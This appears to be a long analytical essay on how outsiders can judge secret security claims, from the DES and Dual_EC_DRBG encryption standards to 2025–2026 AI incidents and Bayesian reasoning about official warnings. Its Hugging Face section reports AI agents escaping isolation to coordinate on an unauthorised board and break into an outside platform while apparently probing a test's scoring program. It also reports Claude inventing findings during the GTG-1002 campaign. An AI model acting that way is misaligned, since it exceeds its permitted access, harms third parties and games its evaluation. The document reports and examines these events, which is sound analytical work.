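### Two encryption standards

Claims about encryption are easier to check than claims about a foreign leader's plans, because anyone with enough skill can study a published cipher. The NSA influenced two American standards without explaining why, and its reasons turned out to be different in each case.

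IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the government adopted it in 1977 after the NSA had reviewed it and influenced the design. Neither IBM nor the NSA explained the choice of the S-boxes, tables that do much of the scrambling by replacing small groups of bits with others. Some cryptographers suspected a back door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read other people's messages.

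In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack on ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker obtains encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If certain differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal parts of the key. But DES resisted the attack unusually well. Coppersmith calculated in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the attack would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes (1,000 terabytes) of text chosen by the attacker.

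Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, revealed that its designers had built in safeguards against this attack from the beginning. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* records that the designers had known about the attack since 1974. IBM and the NSA had kept the reasons for the design secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. Coppersmith gives much of the credit to IBM's own team, so the NSA may deserve less than it often gets. But critics were right that DES's key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in under three days by trying one after another.

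The other standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates the random numbers that software needs to make secret keys. The NSA developed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2006. Outside researchers had already noticed that its numbers were slightly biased. Bruce Schneier pointed out in 2007 that it was also about a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

That August Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that the generator could contain a back door. It uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number s. At each step it releases most of the product sQ as its random output, and uses sP to make the next internal number. Suppose that whoever chose the points made P = dQ and kept the number d. That person could then calculate

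d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

and so learn the next internal number and predict everything that follows. The attacker has to guess a few missing bits, but 32 bytes of output are enough, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Members of a standards committee had noticed the problem earlier without drawing public attention to it.

Schneier publicized the finding in November 2007 in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*. NIST kept the standard until September 2013, when press reports based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden linked Dual_EC_DRBG to a secret program for weakening encryption. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reports that NIST then recommended against using it. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d. *The strange story of “Extended Random”* calls the back door likely but says absolute proof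 is rare in such cases because an innocent explanation is usually possible.

The NSA's earlier record was therefore a poor guide. Someone who trusted it in 2006 because the S-boxes had turned out well would have been wrong about Dual_EC_DRBG. Examining the published designs worked better. Outsiders searched the S-boxes for a back door for years and found none, but they found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG about a year after NIST published it. Users could also see that the generator was slow and biased, which was a good reason to ask why the NSA wanted them to use it.

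### What went with accuracy

The other cases involve claims about events or evidence that outsiders could not study directly. The table compares these cases on four features that might help separate good claims from bad ones.

| | Specific and dated? | Dissent on record? | Independent collection? | Decision waiting? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile estimate, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Very little | Weapons budgets | Far too high |
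| Missile estimate, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Satellites and a Soviet colonel | Weapons budgets | Close |
| Team B, 1976 | Mostly no | Yes, Team B itself | No, it used the CIA's data | Arms policy | Mostly wrong |
| Iraq, 2002 | Mostly no | Yes, but mostly hidden from the public | Little after 1998 | War | Wrong |
| Accident report, 1953 | No | No | No | Payment to the widows | Hollow |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Yes | Yes, among allies | Several services and public satellite images | Sanctions and aid | Right about the attack |

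Independent collection has the best support. The same agencies, with the same rivalries and budgets at stake, wrote the 1960 and 1961 missile estimates. The 1961 forecast looked further ahead than the 1960 forecast for mid-1961 but was far more accurate. By then the agencies had photographs and a human source, which were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. In the Iraqi case, analysts had many reports but interpreted them through one shared assumption, so the number of reports gave them false confidence.

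A claim with a date and a number can still be wrong, as the 1960 estimate was, but the mistake is easier to catch. If Biden's warning had been wrong, the public would have known within a week, while scholars needed decades to assess Team B's broad claims about Soviet intentions. Officials who make dated predictions therefore have more reason to be careful, and outsiders learn sooner whether to trust them next time.

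Agencies dissented from estimates that proved right as well as from ones that proved wrong. The Air Force thought the missile estimates were too low, while the Army and Navy thought they were too high. A dissent deserves more weight when it goes against the dissenter's own interest, but none of these dissents did. For the public, it matters even more whether officials disclose the dissent. Readers of the full Iraq estimate could see that the nuclear claim was disputed, but most citizens learned this only after the invasion.

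In all four failures, someone wanted a particular answer. American officials had a motive in the Ukrainian case too. They were seeking support for sanctions, and NDU Press (2023) describes their disclosures as a deliberate effort to prepare public opinion. It therefore helps to ask whether officials would have benefited even if their claim had been false. The Air Force would have gained from a bigger budget even if the Soviet missiles did not exist. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, and he would have gained little from a false alarm that would have been exposed within days.

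### Which secrets come out

Failed claims are easier to study than successful ones, so the fact that failures outnumber successes in these cases is not evidence that most secret claims are false. Congress investigated the Iraq estimate because nobody could find the weapons, and it probably would not have spent a year on an estimate that proved right. An agency that stops an attack may hide how it did so for decades to protect an informant.

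Some failures stay hidden as well. The accident report was reexamined because an engineer's daughter found it, and the CIA chose which missile documents to publish. Nobody knows how many claims of either kind remain in closed files, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these cases.

Six claims are also too few to establish rules. Someone who already knows how they turned out can almost always find a pattern across four features. The comparison between the two missile estimates is less open to this objection because the same authors assessed the same subject, with better evidence the second time.

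## What could outsiders check in recent security claims about AI?

Most of those answers took years to come out. People judging a claim about frontier AI usually have only a few weeks and whatever evidence a company or agency shows them or fails to hide. Four security claims made between November 2025 and December 2026 differed greatly in how much outsiders could check.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

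Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that attackers had broken in a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably done it during a hacking test, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). Hugging Face had its own records and had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole matter secret from outsiders.

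Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated and published their reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. To write *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR must have had access to some of OpenAI's internal records, since Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems but not how they reasoned. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack.

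METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. This finding is less certain than the message counts, which anyone with complete logs can reproduce. It depends on interpreting what the agents wrote about their own reasoning, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behavior. OpenAI also controlled the internal records, so the public has to trust that it handed over everything relevant.

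### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It kept the model from the public and gave it to large technology companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair their products first. Anthropic described a few flaws in detail but withheld the rest because more than 99 percent of them had not yet been repaired.

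Some of the evidence became public as companies repaired their software. Mozilla announced that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. This is good evidence because Mozilla knows its own code and gains little from admitting to so many flaws. For the flaws that were still undisclosed, Anthropic had hired contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases, but outsiders can't repeat that review.

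Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE gave small open-weight models the pieces of code that contained some of the published flaws, and they spotted many of them. The published examples therefore can't establish how far Mythos was ahead of other models. Fort's test doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, though, because finding the right piece of code among millions of lines is a large part of the work.

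Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos directly, using a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April Mythos became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. These results support Anthropic's general claim that the model is unusually good at hacking, but they don't test the claim about thousands of flaws, because taking over a weakly defended network is a different skill from finding new mistakes in well-maintained software.

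Ten attempts per version is also a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the later version would still get six or more of them about 18 percent of the time. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence that the model improved between April and May, although nine complete attacks leave little doubt that it can do the task. How it would perform against a network with alert defenders remains unknown.

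### The espionage campaign called GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations. The attackers got into a small number of these targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

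Anthropic did not name the victims or publish its evidence that the group worked for China. It also left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that security companies usually release so that others can search their own networks. Victims may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the traces. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities, but it did not name any outside investigator who had examined its logs.

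Several security researchers considered the published evidence too thin. Kevin Beaumont objected that it included no technical traces. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic did not publish the data behind it. If the figure counted commands, an ordinary scanning program would also score highly, since it sends thousands after one click.

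Anthropic first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this within a day to thousands in total, often several per second. It also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented findings, such as login details that did not work. That admission makes the account more credible, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left it out.

In December 2025 an Anthropic employee described the campaign at a House hearing, but this was again the company's own version of events. No victim or independent investigator appears to have published evidence confirming it. As with Anthropic's distillation allegations, most of the proof is in the company's account records. The Mythos results make a largely automated campaign easier to believe, but a test of a 2026 model can't show what attackers did with an older one in September 2025.

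### Two statements about encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. This encryption is designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day solve the mathematical problems that protect most internet traffic. One widely used method, RSA, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. The other, elliptic-curve cryptography, depends on how long it would take to find the number that turns one publicly known point on a curve into another. The same kind of problem hid the suspected back door in Dual_EC_DRBG.

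The NSA had been recommending this move for years because of quantum computers, but now it gave a second reason. It said several AI companies had told the government about discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA did not name the companies or the affected systems. It wrote that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to the systems protecting sensitive information.

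The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies reached this conclusion with the technology companies involved. Some of the companies that made the discoveries therefore helped judge how dangerous those discoveries were, and the agencies did not say whether anyone independent took part.

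The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, though they seem to. The agencies denied that the threat was both immediate and widespread at once, so it could still be immediate for a few systems, or widespread but some years away. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* paraphrases the agencies as calling the danger neither immediate nor widespread, which is more reassuring than what they wrote. The NSA was also addressing people who may need to keep secrets for decades. It warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, so an attack that becomes possible in ten years can expose a message sent today.

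A discovery can also weaken encryption without making it breakable in practice. The best publicly known attack on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method takes only 2¹⁰⁰. That is about 270 million times less work, but a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still need some 40,000 years. If the new method took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. A rich state could then read a few chosen messages, while most people's remained safe for the time being. The agencies' wording is consistent with either the 2¹⁰⁰-step method or the 2⁸⁰-step one.

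Outsiders can't infer much about how serious the discoveries were from the NSA's instructions. The NSA listed six steps, reproduced in gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which begin with an inventory of where an organization uses cryptography and end with isolating or monitoring equipment that it can't upgrade. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes a "strange tension" between the urgent headline and a list that takes months or years to complete. It adds that the steps would be the same however serious the discoveries were.

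Some of the timing also has an ordinary explanation. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that new purchases for national security systems had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. A reminder in December would therefore have made sense anyway, but a routine one would not have mentioned discoveries by AI companies.

### The lattice papers of the same week

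Two days before the warnings, Anthropic had published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, unreleased Claude models had found the results. This cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding certain short paths through a lattice, a regular grid of points that here has hundreds of dimensions. Lattices are used in both of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

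The main result is a method that a quantum computer could use to solve some of the underlying problems faster than before, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Cryptographers call such an algorithm "galactic". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old method takes 2^n steps for a key of size n and the new one takes 2^(n/2 + 500). The new method is faster once n exceeds 1,000. For n = 256, it takes 2^628 steps and the old one only 2^256, so an attacker would stay with the old method.

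Anthropic has published its papers, so anyone with the necessary training can judge the results for themselves. Before publishing, it gave the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of cryptographers. The panel found that the attack fell far short of compromising the current standards and advised organizations to keep migrating, at the highest available security levels (iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*). Anthropic agreed that the attack posed no practical danger but said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics.

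The NSA was probably not reacting to these papers, although many people assumed it was. The agency went on recommending ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are lattice-based, and it would be unlikely to do so if it thought lattice cryptography was at risk. The investor Nic Carter made a similar point in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), though he did not rule out the papers as the cause. The commentator thezvi states in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that separate findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings. That fits the NSA's use of the plural, but neither company has published the findings.

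### What the companies did and said

On the evening of 2 December, eight companies declared their support for the government's guidance: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. (Cybernews' *No longer a drill* also lists SpaceX.) They called for migration "as soon as possible" but did not describe the discoveries either. Eight signatories provide less confirmation if most of them relied on the same briefing, and at least two of them probably supplied the information in it.

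Matthew Prince is the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of internet traffic. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote, adding that he could not yet give all the details. He later said the briefing had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice research.

Asked which systems were at risk, Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that when someone asked whether a common form of RSA had been cracked, he replied, "There are things worse than that", and later deleted the reply. By two in the morning he was writing that "we're not doomed" and that there was time before anyone released the techniques.

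In an interview the day before the warnings, Prince called his view that AI would weaken encryption a "hunch". He said that none of the mathematical results AI labs had announced so far would compromise modern encryption, but that labs could not immediately publish one that would (Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*). Readers could not have known whether someone briefed him after the interview or he already knew and was being discreet.

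Prince also had something to gain, which is a reason to discount his tone. Cloudflare has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022, and its shares rose 15 percent the next day, according to Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet*. His company's actions are better evidence because they cost money. Cloudflare brought forward its own deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. But a company that knew nothing about the discoveries might do the same because the NSA had told everyone to hurry.

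An internal message at OpenAI is another indirect sign. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Free Press Journal adds that the order restricted OpenAI's cryptography work but did not end it, and that the company has not publicly confirmed the message. A lab might give this order after finding such a breakthrough or out of fear that it would find one.

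### Reading between the lines

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go, tried to work out what the NSA was hiding from what it recommended. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The NSA tells everyone to move to post-quantum methods, so it has no new worry about ML-KEM or ML-DSA.
2. Where that isn't possible yet, it accepts an older list of algorithms from 2015.
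3. That list includes large versions of RSA and a 384-bit elliptic curve, but no 256-bit curve.
4. Therefore 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

The third step is the weak one because the NSA had dropped 256-bit curves from its approved list years before these discoveries, so it would have left them out whether or not anyone had found a new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said that "rediscovering a decade-old cryptographic policy" was not the same as finding a breakthrough. Matishak and Martin likewise note that the NSA does not say the methods it wants removed have been broken or weakened. Valsorda may still be right, but the list is much weaker evidence for his claim than it first appears.

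Valsorda also found some comfort in the lattice papers. He wrote that they show the labs are examining the new standards, and that this was the best attack the labs had found. But companies were keeping other discoveries secret that week, so outsiders can't assume that the best published attack is the strongest one a lab has found.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA dropped 256-bit curves in 2015 because it knew of a weakness, and that it is warning others now only because AI models can find the same weakness. If so, the NSA and its allies could have been reading selected messages for years. This would explain both the 2015 list and the 2026 warning, but so would the simpler account that the agency chose longer keys out of caution and learned of a weakness later. Wang offers no direct evidence for his version.

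Outsiders also disagree about RSA. Wang, citing the Financial Times, says the discovery does not affect it, while Prince told people to assume it does. The NSA suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if a practical attack on keys of that size existed. But that doesn't protect the many systems that use shorter keys. The chief of one security company told gHale that 95 percent of the certificates the company sees among its customers still use 2,048-bit RSA and that none are post-quantum.

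Many specialists claimed only what the public evidence supported. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that the cryptographers he talks to were taking the warnings "deadly seriously" because the timetable had changed. These views are compatible because an organization can decide to replace old encryption sooner without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

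### The price of a vague warning

There was a good reason to withhold the details. If the discoveries include a usable attack, publishing it would help thieves and foreign intelligence services before banks and hospitals could replace their encryption. Replacing it is slow, especially when it is built into a device and the owner has to buy a new one.

The secrecy also did harm. The price of Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove who owns which coins, fell by as much as 14 percent after Prince's posts, although Torpey found no public evidence of a practical way to break its cryptography. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wanted the researchers to publish their results. In The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026), he complains of a "toxic social game" in which people try to move up the "leak chain".

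Buterin's remedy would be reckless if an attack worked, but his complaint about leaks is fair. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on one of Anthropic's lattice papers, posted its title with the letters scrambled, and by the next morning someone had unscrambled it. When people who trade in the affected assets are briefed, some may profit from what the public doesn't know.

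By 4 December the agencies and the companies had still not said what the discoveries were, and remarks by Elon Musk and Chen gave outsiders nothing new to check. Musk, who had helped spread the earlier rumors, wrote that day that there was "no immediate risk". Chen had to deny a hoax claim about a mathematical proof that would have made quantum computers much less special.

### What made the difference

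| | Evidence outside the claimant's control | Outside examiner | Could others repeat the check? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | The victim's records | METR and Redwood | Only with OpenAI's logs | Whether the logs were complete |
| Mythos Preview | Repaired software | AI Security Institute | Yes, with access to the model | Performance against alert defenders |
| GTG-1002 | Records of unnamed victims | None named | No | Who did it, and how much Claude did |
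| Encryption warnings | None made public | None named | Yes, if someone published the method | What the discoveries are |

The first two claims were easier to check because each involved an outside organization with its own evidence. Hugging Face, as the victim, could have contradicted OpenAI, and Mozilla, as the software maker, could have said that the flaws were false alarms. The victims of GTG-1002 could also contradict Anthropic, but they have stayed silent and are not obliged to speak.

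Encryption claims would normally be the easiest of the four to check. A mathematical attack works the same way for everyone, so a skilled outsider can test it without trusting the person who found it. This can happen quickly, as it did with the lattice papers, when the outside panel's verdict came out the same day. The discoveries behind the NSA's warning may be just as easy to verify, but showing someone the proof also gives that person the attack.

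Waiting may therefore help outsiders more in the encryption case than with GTG-1002. Once enough systems have moved to new algorithms, the companies can publish what they found, just as software makers reveal a flaw after repairing it. Until then, the agencies could say when they learned of the discoveries and whether any independent cryptographers have examined them. Anthropic named the panel that reviewed its lattice papers, and naming any reviewers of the secret discoveries would not help an attacker.

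## How should someone without access judge a secret claim?

Until the companies publish the weaknesses they found in encryption, everyone else has to decide how far to believe them and what to do in the meantime. Two simple approaches, deferring to the people who have seen the evidence and ignoring whatever outsiders can't check, save a lot of work but lead to predictable mistakes.

### Deferring to insiders

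Insiders know more, which is a good reason to listen to them, but access to secrets can also make people worse at judging. Daniel Ellsberg, who analyzed the Vietnam War at the Pentagon and RAND and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger about this in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger entered government. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir.

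Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first be thrilled by his new clearances, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without them. After about two weeks he would start to think everyone else was a fool. He would need two or three years to notice that the secret information was often inaccurate and could mislead him as much as a newspaper. By then he would have stopped learning from people without clearances, because whenever one of them gave advice he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" He would also have to lie to them carefully, so he would think mainly about what he wanted them to believe.

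This is the recollection of one man who had broken with the system he describes. But Ellsberg says he saw the same fault in himself, and the 2002 Iraq estimate shows what can happen when analysts with secret reports stop questioning a shared assumption. *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, on Ellsberg's website, adds that officials take pride in being trusted with secrets until keeping them becomes part of their identity. Such an official may withhold harmless information without considering whether the public needs it.

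Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty may be no better than chance. That seems too pessimistic for cryptography, where other specialists can find the mistake in a faulty proof, but it is a more serious worry for forecasts of what a foreign leader will do.

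Deference also gives no guidance when experts seem to disagree. Before the encryption warnings, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had made breakthroughs in cryptography. Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin developer, expected the news to be "probably a nothingburger" in its immediate practical effects, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. A reader who only wanted to know whom to trust would have missed that they could both be right, since a breakthrough can exist without having immediate practical effects.

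### Ignoring what nobody can check

Someone who has seen officials mislead the public may refuse to believe any official claim without proof. The Reuters Institute (2026) uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the more extreme view that no source of knowledge can be trusted.

Ignoring a claim assumes that officials would have made it just as often if it were false. That assumption is rarely true. It was wrong for the warnings about Ukraine, and governments that discounted them lost months of preparation.

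The encryption story was more than a rumor. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement, which OpenAI published on 5 December, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Outsiders still can't check how serious the weaknesses are, but the companies would have little reason to invent a mathematical discovery that they may later have to publish.

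### Five kinds of evidence about experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert makes, including how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree;
- what other experts think of the two, as shown by credentials for example;
- the experts' interests and biases;
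- their past record.

Goldman's novice can't follow the technical argument but can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. This helps less with secret claims, because an official can meet any objection by saying that the answer is classified. An outsider without access may still be highly skilled. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic published two results by Claude Mythos, one against a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one against a weakened version of the AES cipher. The next day, an outside cryptographer wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the two were very different in quality. The same cryptographer could do little to assess the December discoveries, because there was nothing to read.

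A source's interests are easier to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The gap suggests that a favorable result from a company deserves less weight than an unfavorable one. It doesn't prove that anyone lied, since companies may mainly fund studies of their most promising drugs.

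AI labs have competing interests. Closed-model labs benefit when governments worry about open-weight models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out, so they would probably warn about open models even if the danger were small. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that business is sound while assuring governments that their models are safe. A statement that a discovery is real but not urgent suits both audiences, though it may also be true.

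Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. His example is a prediction that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Few people can check that now, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to on the day. Outsiders can check an agency's dated predictions in the same way, provided they compare similar tasks, since an agency that counts missiles well may still be bad at guessing intentions.

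### How much to change one's mind

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, one turns the claim's probability into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

One example is the claim that an AI company has found a method that will let a rich state break a widely used form of encryption within five years. The numbers below are invented to show how an outsider could judge this claim.

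1. A reader starts at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4.
2. An agency issues a warning. The reader thinks it is twice as likely to do so if the claim is true, so the odds become 2 to 4, or 33 percent.
3. A bank whose own cryptographers have examined the method pays to replace its encryption years early. The reader considers this six times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 12 to 4, or 75 percent.

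Now suppose the bank never saw the method and is paying only because of the agency's warning. The bank would be just as likely to pay if the claim were false, so the likelihood ratio for its decision is 1, and the reader should stay at 33 percent.

Goldman proves this for experts who agree with each other. He calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" if that person is as likely to follow another's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Even if the bank heeds only 40 percent of the agency's warnings, its decision adds no evidence if it heeds true and false warnings equally often. To add evidence, the bank needs an independent source, such as a separate experiment, or it has to examine the agency's reasons critically enough that it might have rejected them.

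Treating followers as independent witnesses produces far too much confidence. If the reader at 33 percent counted each of the eight companies' endorsements of the government's guidance as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability would rise above 99 percent. Market prices also add little independent evidence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply that week, but investors were mostly reacting to the same public warnings.

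The joint statement of 5 December is a mixed case. Separate discoveries by two labs are much better evidence than two labs endorsing one finding. But outsiders learned of the separate discoveries through a single statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The White House shared that statement alongside one from Jay Clayton. Outsiders should therefore treat these messages as roughly one piece of evidence about how serious the weaknesses are.

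The method doesn't determine which ratios to use. If the reader thinks the bank's decision is only three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the answer falls from 75 to 60 percent. Trying several values is a useful check on whether the conclusion holds.

### Why official warnings are vague

A warning may deserve a ratio as low as 2 even if the officials who issue it are honest. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver whose interests partly differ. In the model, the sender reveals only which broad range the truth falls in.

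Suppose, for example, that a threat's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The public wants to make an effort equal to the severity, and officials always want 0.1 more than that. If people believed officials' exact figures, an official who saw a threat of 0.5 would report 0.6, and people would learn to discount what they heard.

Broad categories avoid this problem. With these numbers, the most informative honest system has two messages, "minor" for threats below 0.3 and "serious" for those above. The public responds to each with effort equal to the average threat in its range, 0.15 or 0.65. An official who sees a threat of exactly 0.3 wants an effort of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so no official gains by choosing the wrong word. But "serious" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. If officials wanted 0.25 more effort than the public, even two categories would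 fail, and the public would learn nothing from what officials said.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that full honesty is possible when the speaker and listener have identical interests, and that talk is useless when their interests are directly opposed. The NSA and the public both want secure encryption, but the agency may want people to move faster than they would choose to. Vague phrases such as "significant threat" fit this model of partly shared interests well, but they also fit the simpler explanation that more detail would help attackers.

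A statement is more credible when the speaker risks more by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories assume either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold information but not lie, although there are many possibilities in between. An official under oath or a company addressing investors risks penalties for a false statement, while an anonymous official who tells a reporter that "the world is not ending" risks much less.

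### When silence is bad news

If people can withhold facts but not lie about them, silence usually counts against them. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) shows that buyers will expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to his product. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, one at each level, and each seller can prove the quality. If all stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so every seller with a 6 or better would offer proof. The average among the remaining sellers would then be 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would offer proof too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from offering proof, and buyers correctly take silence to mean a 1.

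The reasoning fails if some sellers have no results to disclose. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's own tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

A secrecy law has a similar effect. Suppose half of all labs have good security and each of those labs could prove it. If all labs were free to speak, those with good security would offer proof, so any silent lab would have bad security. If the law silenced 60 percent of labs regardless of their security, a silent lab would still have a 37.5 percent chance of having good security, compared with 50 percent for labs overall.

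Someone without access should therefore ask whether the speaker was free to disclose the missing evidence. The NSA may have been unable to name the affected systems safely, so outsiders can infer little from its silence on that point. Anthropic could apparently have released the technical traces of the GTG-1002 campaign, and its account is weaker without them. Secrecy law only partly excuses a government's silence, because officials can create the rule that prevents them from speaking. The White House, for example, described its testing framework as unclassified and later withheld it as classified.

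### What outsiders can observe

Labs and agencies leave traces they did not produce to persuade the public. These traces are often better evidence than their statements, though each kind has its own gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Which agency buys from which lab, when, and up to what amount | Ceilings can far exceed spending, and classified purchases may not appear |
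| Court records | Sworn statements, internal emails and concessions | They cover only what the parties dispute |
| Securities filings | Revenue, debts, large customers and risks the company admits to investors | Lawyers list remote risks beside real ones |
| Satellite images of data centers | Size, speed of construction and rough power capacity | They don't show which models run inside |
| Hiring | Which skills an organization wants, and who leaves | Plans change, and people leave for private reasons |
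| Independent tests | What a model can do under stated conditions | The developer may choose which model the tester gets |

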